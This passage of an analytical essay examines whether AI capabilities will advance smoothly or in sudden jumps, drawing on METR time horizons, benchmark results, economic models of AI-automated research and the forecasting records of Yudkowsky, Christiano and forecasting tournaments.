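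Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI and compared this with how long the task took people. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A small improvement in capability within the 2-to-30-minute range could look like a jump.

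This correction probably strengthens the case for a trend break in 2024. From GPT-4 until about o1, the leading models were in or near the easy range, so their horizons could grow quickly with only modest improvement in ability. Horizons have since grown even faster, in a range where gains are harder. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, estimates that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

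### Why single benchmarks mislead

Narrower measures show larger surprises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in May 2026 that two of that year's models had exceeded its trend for cyber tasks. This could mean a new trend or two separate jumps, and results from later models should make clear which. Even a lead of a few months could matter in this area, because a model might find weaknesses in software before defenders have tools good enough to fix them.

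The sharpest rise has been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the AI has to work out. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

The test had no history before its launch, so there is no earlier trend to compare the rise to 62.7% with. If we assumed that AI had been gaining half a point a year, the rise would equal about 124 years of progress, a "large" jump by AI Impacts' definition, but that number would be meaningless because the rate is made up. A score near zero can also hide improvement, as with emergent abilities.

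The test setup can affect a score as much as the model does. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. The odds of success on the standard harness rose by a factor of about 330 from March to September, while changing the harness raised them by a factor of about 590. The second figure is very sensitive to the last few failures, but the comparison shows that people could easily mistake a change in the test for a leap in AI.

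Astra's score on the ECI was close to trend in the same month. Gradualists predict this pattern of abrupt changes on a narrow test and steady progress on a broad index. The pattern also results partly from how the index works, since one surprising score out of nearly 40 can't move it far.

### A series of S-curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) doubt that METR's data shows steady exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that progress had already begun to slow.

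They also proposed a model with two S-curves. One represents the basic ability of language models and the other represents training in reasoning:

horizon = c × base × (1 + k × reasoning)

The constants *c* and *k* set how much each part contributes. In their fit, the base improved fastest in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to improve fastest in June 2026. Because the two parts are multiplied, reasoning can keep the total growing as the base levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one flattens. On this view, the smooth trend came from a succession of inventions, and it will end unless someone makes another of similar importance.

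Later results have not fit the single S-curve. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, which this curve places in June 2025. The best horizon then was below GPT-5's three hours, so the ceiling should be at most about six hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although its interval extended down to 5, and Astra is reportedly at about 40.

The two-curve model is harder to rule out because it agreed with METR's trend until about July 2026. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, a time horizon of three hours in August 2025 would grow to about nine hours by July 2026. The model allows roughly one more doubling, to perhaps 18 hours, after the reasoning curve passes its steepest point. The calculation is crude, and METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but Astra seems well above that limit.

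Ge and colleagues did not claim to have a firm forecast. They had few data points, tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and described continued exponential growth as plausible. Adding a third curve for whatever has driven progress in 2026 could make their model fit again, but the model would then be very hard to test, because it could fit almost any record if new curves can always be added.

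Their idea still weakens Shulman's gradualist argument that progress would be smooth because thousands of small contributions average out. If two large inventions can produce an equally smooth chart, the smoothness is poor evidence that there were thousands of contributions. We also can't predict from a smooth record whether the next invention will arrive late and leave a plateau, or be much bigger than the last two and produce a jump.

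### Whether researchers choose smooth benchmarks

Someone who expects a jump can object that these measures were bound to look smooth. Researchers want tests that distinguish between models, so they tend to drop those on which every model scores zero or nearly 100%. Developers then compete for small gains on the remaining tests, which adds intermediate scores to the curve. By the time a benchmark becomes popular, any abrupt rise in scores may be over or may never have been recorded. Lewis similarly notes that benchmarks are partly shaped by the models they test, and applies this point to the acceleration of 2024.

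Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a small and biased sample. METR acknowledges that a computer can score all its original tasks, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with clear right answers greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work.

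OpenAI's data on its own research supports him about the level of ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is far below a working week.

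Neither the 50% horizon nor the 80% horizon shows a jump, but the rate of progress is less clear. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months on this fit, not much slower than METR's rate. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam's claim that it has grown far more slowly than forecasters expected. However, the 80% figures are little more than guesses because they are based on only two ranges of task length.

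METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are the best support for the selection objection. Judgement about what to work on may be the ability that matters most for automating research, and the models have had no successes on one test of it, so the test can't show a trend. The models may be improving steadily in ways the staff's verdicts don't capture, or the first useful design could come with little warning, and smooth progress on programming tasks is weak evidence for either possibility.

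Selection can't explain everything, though. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, before most of the models now on its chart existed. Later models could have landed far above or below the trend line, but they pulled steadily ahead of it, as one would expect from a trend break. Both METR's chart and the ECI also show a change of pace in 2024, so they can show departures from a straight line.

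### What a ten-year jump would mean for AI

A jump equal to a given number of years of progress is a far larger improvement in AI than it was in explosives. If time horizons double every four months, two years of progress doubles them six times, a 64-fold increase. The table shows what jumps of different sizes would mean for a system that can already do a week's work.

| Size of jump | Increase in time horizon | New horizon, starting from one working week |
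|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | About three weeks |
| 1 year | 8-fold | Eight weeks |
| 2 years | 64-fold | More than a year |
| 3 years | 512-fold | About ten years |
| 10 years | About a billion-fold | About 20 million years |

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for even a moderate jump would exclude some advances that most people would call sudden jumps. If a company released a model that could do a year's work when the best previous model could do a week's, the company might gain a decisive lead, but the jump would be only two years by AI Impacts' measure. A ten-year jump would require a time horizon far longer than human history. The threshold is also very high on the ECI, where ten years of progress at 15 points a year is 150 points, and the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is about 41.

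The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is almost no evidence for the gradualist view, because we would expect to see none whether or not a decisive jump was coming. A threshold of one year is more informative. On the two broad measures, o1-preview reaches it only if we use the slowest earlier rate, and Opus 4.6 only if its true horizon was near the top of METR's range. This favours the gradualist view only somewhat, because Yudkowsky also expected most trends to continue in the short run.

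The number of years also depends on which period we use to measure the trend. A 64-fold gain is two years of progress if horizons double every four months, but three and a half if they double every seven. Each time the trend speeds up, the same improvement counts as a smaller jump. A field that kept accelerating could therefore produce ever larger steps while its jumps, measured in years, stayed the same size or shrank.

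For questions about who might gain a decisive advantage, it may be better to measure how long the rest of the field takes to match a new system. A two-year lead could matter enormously in AI, even though the *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump barely changed shipping. This measure requires only a ranking of models, so it also avoids Lewis's objection about units. But nobody can calculate it until the others have caught up.

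## Whether AI doing AI research would break the trend

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If better AI speeds up this research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could accelerate in a way that shipbuilding and bridge-building never did. Gradualists ask for a specific reason to expect a jump, and this feedback loop is a leading candidate. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

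In 2018 AI Impacts replied that this argument was unconvincing, since positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. It said two things would make the argument strong: a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, and a quantitative model that predicted very fast growth in intelligence from how the relevant variables actually affect one another. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to build such models.

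### When the loop sustains itself

Most of them start from a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the quality of AI software, scaled so that when it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much useful work. *L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

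If *L* stays fixed, progress slows as *A* rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling *A* doubles the amount of research those chips can do. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller, so Good's conclusion doesn't follow from automation alone.

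The table shows three cases with λ = 0.8, each starting with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| β | Months for each of the first six doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7, 9.1, 8.5 | 61 |
| 1.3 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48, 68 | 203 |

At a steady pace, six doublings would take 72 months. When β is 0.7, the acceleration sustains itself, but after five years AI is only about one doubling ahead of the steady pace, so a self-sustaining loop can be slow. When β is 0.3, software quality becomes infinite after 41 months, so the model must stop being realistic before then. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that growth in finite systems typically slows well before such a point and follows an S-curve. Nobody knows when growth would slow in automated AI research.

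Even the fastest of these curves is smooth. AI Impacts accepted that the loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but said it could look much like one to people living through it. Suppose a company in the first row of the table releases a model once a year. Software quality doubles in the first year, nearly triples in the second and rises almost twelvefold in the third. Measured against the original pace of one doubling a year, the third release is a jump of about two and a half years, though someone inside the company with weekly measurements would see no jump.

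### What limited computing power changes

AI researchers have to test their ideas for improvements, usually by training models. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. A million automated researchers would be much less useful if they had to share the same chips.

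Suppose that labour and experiments contribute equally to research effort, so that *L* is the square root of their product, and that only labour grows. The exponent on labour then falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Progress still accelerates when β is 0.3 but no longer does when β is 0.7. If every idea needs a fixed number of experiments, extra labour adds nothing once all the chips are in use. It is unclear which assumption is closer to the truth. One attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments produced inconclusive findings, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

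Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the loop could get around this limit. Better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Training each new generation can also take months, but a similar reply applies. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, although it then gives up the better model it could have trained in the full time.

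But some algorithms help only when developers have more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *T* is training computation. If *T* is fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing.

AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose that training a model requires two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling, however good AI becomes at that step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and a short one would look like a jump on a chart. They think growth spurts are likely because AI is better at some parts of model training than others. They expect it to help most where improvements are easy to check, such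 as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs.

### Estimates of how strong the loop is

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model was one of the first formal models of how AI might speed up its own development. His best guess was that AI able to do all of the world's cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do 20% of them. In his simulations, AI automating research shortened the transition by a factor of about 2.5.

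Davidson's median estimate for this transition was about three years, but he gave it a 25% chance of taking less than a year and an 80% chance of taking less than ten. These figures depended heavily on how hard AGI would be to train. He assumed that it would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. With 10^31, the chance of a transition in under a year rose to 40%. He got these results without assuming a discontinuity, but his model relies on many guesses and predates the coding agents that AI companies now use.

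Eth and Davidson later tried to estimate the loop's strength from recent data. When software quality has been growing at a steady rate, λ/β equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They found that AI software had probably been improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put the ratio above 1. They therefore concluded that fully automated research would probably accelerate.

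Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this approach treats a large number of weak researchers as a substitute for a brilliant one. He replaces the single measure of software quality with capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of a given amount of computing power on those tasks. In his model, both must improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself if the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

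If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit research output. Suppose people must do 20% of the tasks. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour can raise output at most fivefold, because the people who did the other 80% can move to these tasks. With the more flexible proportions in Tadepalli's main estimate, the limit is about 62-fold. If only capability improves, the supply of AI labour doesn't grow, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

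For each condition he calculates a return on research, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that AI has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research labour has grown about 2.4-fold, giving a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and estimates from METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. After excluding progress that came from more computing power, he gets a return of 3.45.

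Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the input ranges, which he chose to cover the published estimates.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. One of his sources implies that the computing power needed for a fixed task falls more than threefold a year, while another implies an improvement of only about 9% a year after excluding gains that depend on scale. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

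Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he acknowledges is one of the biggest potential obstacles. Including it would probably lower the 49%. But the model assumes that AI never fully automates research, and it counts AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency. Some forecasts of very fast progress depend on these possibilities.

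Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. In their data, doubling effective compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so λ/β is about 1. For acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency then has to at least double research effort, which works out at about 15% more effort for each point on the index.

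They estimate the actual figure at 9%. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency produces only about one and a half times as much research effort.

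The return has probably been rising, which makes this result less reassuring. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the loop appears to be strengthening, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list is that AI algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If this were right and their other assumptions held, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But they think a fourfold gain in productivity is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point. Productivity gains on human tasks also overstate the gain in total research effort, because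 research needs more than labour.

### What AI companies report about their own research

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

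Even a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could have only a modest direct effect on the pace of research. If every task is necessary and people still do the other 74%, research can go at most about 35% faster.

We can also use the index to roughly check Tadepalli's capability estimate. His main figures imply that the share of research only people can do has been shrinking by about 92% a year. The share that Claude does not lead fell from about 99% to 74% in half a year, a rate of about 44% a year. If we put this slower rate into his formula and change nothing else, the return on capability drops from 3.45 to about 0.8, below the threshold. This is weak evidence against his estimate, because a company may be slow to hand over work that AI could already lead, and two measurements are too few to establish a trend. But it suggests that efficiency may not be the only obstacle.

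Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures from the companies. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

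Most of these figures measure how much companies use AI, or how well it does on part of the work, rather than how much faster research goes. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and a tiny share may still be small after growing a hundredfold. The OpenAI figure does show that the company values AI research labour enough to give up computing power for it.

METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This finding is more informative because it concerns the results of the research. But a one-time shift to a faster steady pace would not show that the loop sustains itself. The pace would have to keep rising without a growing supply of chips and people, and AI companies have been adding both.

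### How much faster progress might become

Even if the loop sustains itself, progress could accelerate too gradually to count as a jump. In Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 eventually means that each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work, raises the pace of progress by only about 5%, so it would take about 47 doublings to make progress ten times as fast. With a return of 2.21, near the top of his range, it would take fewer than three. His 49% includes both kinds of case, so the proportion of simulations with anything like a sudden jump must be lower.

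Progress could also speed up greatly as soon as research is automated, before the feedback loop has had time to take effect. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all the research, companies will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If effective research labour rose a hundredfold and λ were 0.5, progress would become ten times as fast, even if it later slowed down. The break in trend would be sharp if a company automated its research all at once, and gradual if AI took over the work task by task. So far, the rise in Anthropic's index looks more like the gradual case, though it has still been quick.

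MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would bring three to five years of progress, at 2025 rates, in a single year. That would be roughly 45 to 75 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. By AI Impacts' method, it would put AI two to four years ahead of the trend, well short of a ten-year jump. In METR's 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, which is an acceleration of about this size. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%.

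MacAskill also gives a 10 to 20% chance to much larger explosions. This is higher than the 5% that Shah took as his starting point for a sudden jump, but MacAskill means very fast progress, which could still be continuous.

How far such an explosion could go depends on how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimated those limits partly by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's. In a later discussion, one of the two agreed that their range was much too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range also includes lower limits, but these matter less here because they only make a modest explosion smaller.

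The loop could matter most by widening the gap between competitors. If two companies both follow the fastest path in the table, with one six months behind the other, the leader's software is about 1.5 times as good as its rival's after one year and almost five times as good after three. The rival is still only six months behind, and progress at both companies has been smooth. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power. The leader might gain a decisive advantage without a jump, but only if acceleration continued long enough and its rivals couldn't copy its methods in the meantime.

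## What forecasting track records show

Models of AI-driven research depend on inputs that nobody can measure well, so it helps to check whose earlier forecasts came true. A forecast is most useful if someone wrote it down in advance, with a probability and a clear test. Few predictions about sudden jumps meet that standard. Many more concern how good AI would be by a given date, and most people have guessed too low on those.

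### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky have one scored disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the probability of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that this met the bet's condition.

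If we take the two figures as exactly 8% and 16%, Yudkowsky gave an AI win twice the probability that Christiano did, so he scores one bit better. If no AI had won, Christiano would have scored only about an eighth of a bit better, because his 92% was 1.095 times Yudkowsky's 84%. The margins differ because both men expected AI to fail. If the true chance of an AI win was about 11.6%, neither would have scored better on average.

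Christiano had suggested doubling Yudkowsky's weight as a forecaster if Yudkowsky won. Christiano later agreed that this was unreasonable as general advice, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. Another participant would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%. Christiano had also invited Yudkowsky to claim more credit by naming a higher probability in advance, but the figure stayed at 16%.

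Before the result, Christiano said that losing the bet might move him from a 30% chance of a hard takeoff to 50%. This implies that a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't, which is more than the factor of 2 that one bit of evidence would justify. He explained that a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth scaling.

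But he also said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, and the work had little economic value. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

These two statements are only loosely consistent. A win could show that people make large gains quickly when they turn to a neglected problem, which would make sudden progress elsewhere somewhat easier to imagine. But the gradualist argument is about crowded fields, so by Christiano's own reasoning, losing the bet shouldn't have changed his mind much about it.

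The bet also didn't distinguish Yudkowsky's theory from ordinary optimism about deep learning. A gradualist who expected rapid progress in mathematics would have earned the same bit. One participant took Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, and thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion.

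The result also depended on which problems were set. Christiano noted that an AI would have four attempts, and that one of those contests might happen to suit machines. A former medallist pointed out that in 2015 a program built for the purpose might have solved five of the six problems without coming close to solving the last.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes a similar case at the 2025 Olympiad. Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below.

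AI could already solve problems of this difficulty. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. A year earlier AlphaProof, Google's specialised theorem prover, had solved an Olympiad problem rated 40. When researchers gave the 2025 problems to models already public, the best one solved the hardest of the five. Epoch AI concludes that the new models improved mainly in reliability, since they produced five proofs without a logical gap in a single attempt at each problem.

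If this is right, the "yes" came from steady improvement passing a medal threshold on a favourable set of problems. Christiano had also given a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, and in 2025 neither model solved it. A year later, several systems scored 42 out of 42, Ajeya Cotra reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). We can't read this as a jump either, because the hardest problem's difficulty varies so much from year to year that two contests are a poor measure of progress.

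### Disputes over personal records

A single question can't establish that someone is a good forecaster. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) complained that Yudkowsky acted as though he had a strong record when he had hardly any. Yudkowsky had mocked users of Metaculus, a site that collects and scores predictions, for being slow to realise that AI might arrive soon, but he hadn't published a forecast there for comparison.

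Jotto999 set four requirements for a track record. The forecaster has to state each prediction beforehand, define it clearly enough that people will agree on whether it came true, and attach a probability. There must also be enough predictions to rule out luck and selective memory.

The last requirement is hard to meet. Suppose Yudkowsky and Christiano answered a long series of independent questions, Yudkowsky always said 16%, Christiano always said 8%, and the correct probability was always 16%. Each question would add about 0.05 bits of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour on average, so it would take nearly 90 questions for the evidence to favour him by 20 to 1.

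Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had claimed to have better judgement about AI than most Metaculus users, not that he had a good track record. Jotto999 accepted this and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the essay. Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. When the Metaculus estimate for an early form of general AI moved about five years closer in April 2022, he had asked publicly what the forecast would look like in three years. He meant that it would move again, and it did a month later.

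Eli Tyre answered that if the estimate had not changed, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another participant thought most Metaculus users would also have expected a shift of that size at some point within three years. The estimate was very unstable. It was 2036 at one point in July 2022, 2043 that September, and later 2038, so anyone who predicted a five-year move in either direction would have been right.

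Yudkowsky's general complaint is stronger than this example suggests. Someone who expects their own forecast to move earlier should move it now. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates. In the largest expert survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer in one year. If forecasts keep shifting earlier, forecasters are probably underestimating the pace of AI, but that doesn't show whether progress will be sudden.

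The two sides also disputed who had done better in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky said he had. Zack Davis offered some support, pointing out that Hanson had expected AI to learn from CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing, whereas language models learned from ordinary writing first. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had also been much closer on how soon AI would become important, and that Hanson's estimate of around 300 years was especially poor.

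On the question of jumps, Christiano thought events had favoured Hanson. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team taking over the world from a basement, but leading AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts that gained most from scale and engineering. One participant replied that small teams could still lead, since OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, someone counted nearly 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and the participant accepted this as evidence against his position.

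This is modest evidence for the gradualist claim that valuable fields attract many people and a lot of money. It counts more against Yudkowsky's 2008 story than against jumps in general, because a team of 300 could still produce a jump.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's early forecasts. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more than to those of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time.

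Garfinkel described these examples as cherry-picked and said a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had found them while reading old white papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and he agreed that this matters for judging how typical they are. Looking back on the discussion, he said that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

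One critic replied that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record, and that counting errors favours people who make no bold claims. The critic also thought that the field's movement towards Yudkowsky's ideas over the previous decade was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel answered that original thinking is a different skill from giving accurate probabilities, and that judging whether the risk of disaster is 5% or 99% requires the latter.

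Garfinkel distinguishes between trusting a forecaster and assessing his arguments. Yudkowsky's early mistakes all involved expecting a sudden transformation too soon, which is a reason to discount his confidence. They don't weaken his arguments about thresholds or missing ideas, which people can assess without trusting him. Hanson, the early gradualist, made large mistakes in the opposite direction, so comparing the two men's records doesn't clearly favour either view.

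### What groups of forecasters expected

Groups have produced a larger body of scored forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes one of the earliest efforts to focus on AI, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. After the first year, the results were higher than the forecasters expected, at levels they had considered very unlikely. Steinhardt said that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

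Larger groups with better credentials made the same kind of mistake. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in the subjects concerned and others were superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities for four AI results from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

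| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts gave about the same probability of Olympiad gold as Christiano did. The superforecasters gave 2.3%, which would put them 2.8 bits behind Yudkowsky on the same scoring as before.

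The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So the low AI forecasts probably reflect something particular to AI, or to how people think about it, rather than general pessimism about technology.

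Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the combined forecast still didn't beat the trend algorithm. This is encouraging for gradualists, who rely on trends, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A method that succeeds on such questions could still fail on AI.

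People who already expected fast AI progress were better at forecasting benchmark results. AI Digest, which explains AI developments, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results. A blank in the table's second column means that OpenAI's o3 model, announced around the time the survey opened, didn't change the starting figure.

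| Measure | Starting figure | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
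| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 represents human expert performance. It was too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The largest error was on revenue, which reached nearly twice the forecast even though these respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group.

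They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where forecasters doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expert training. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Together, the forecasts score slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill.

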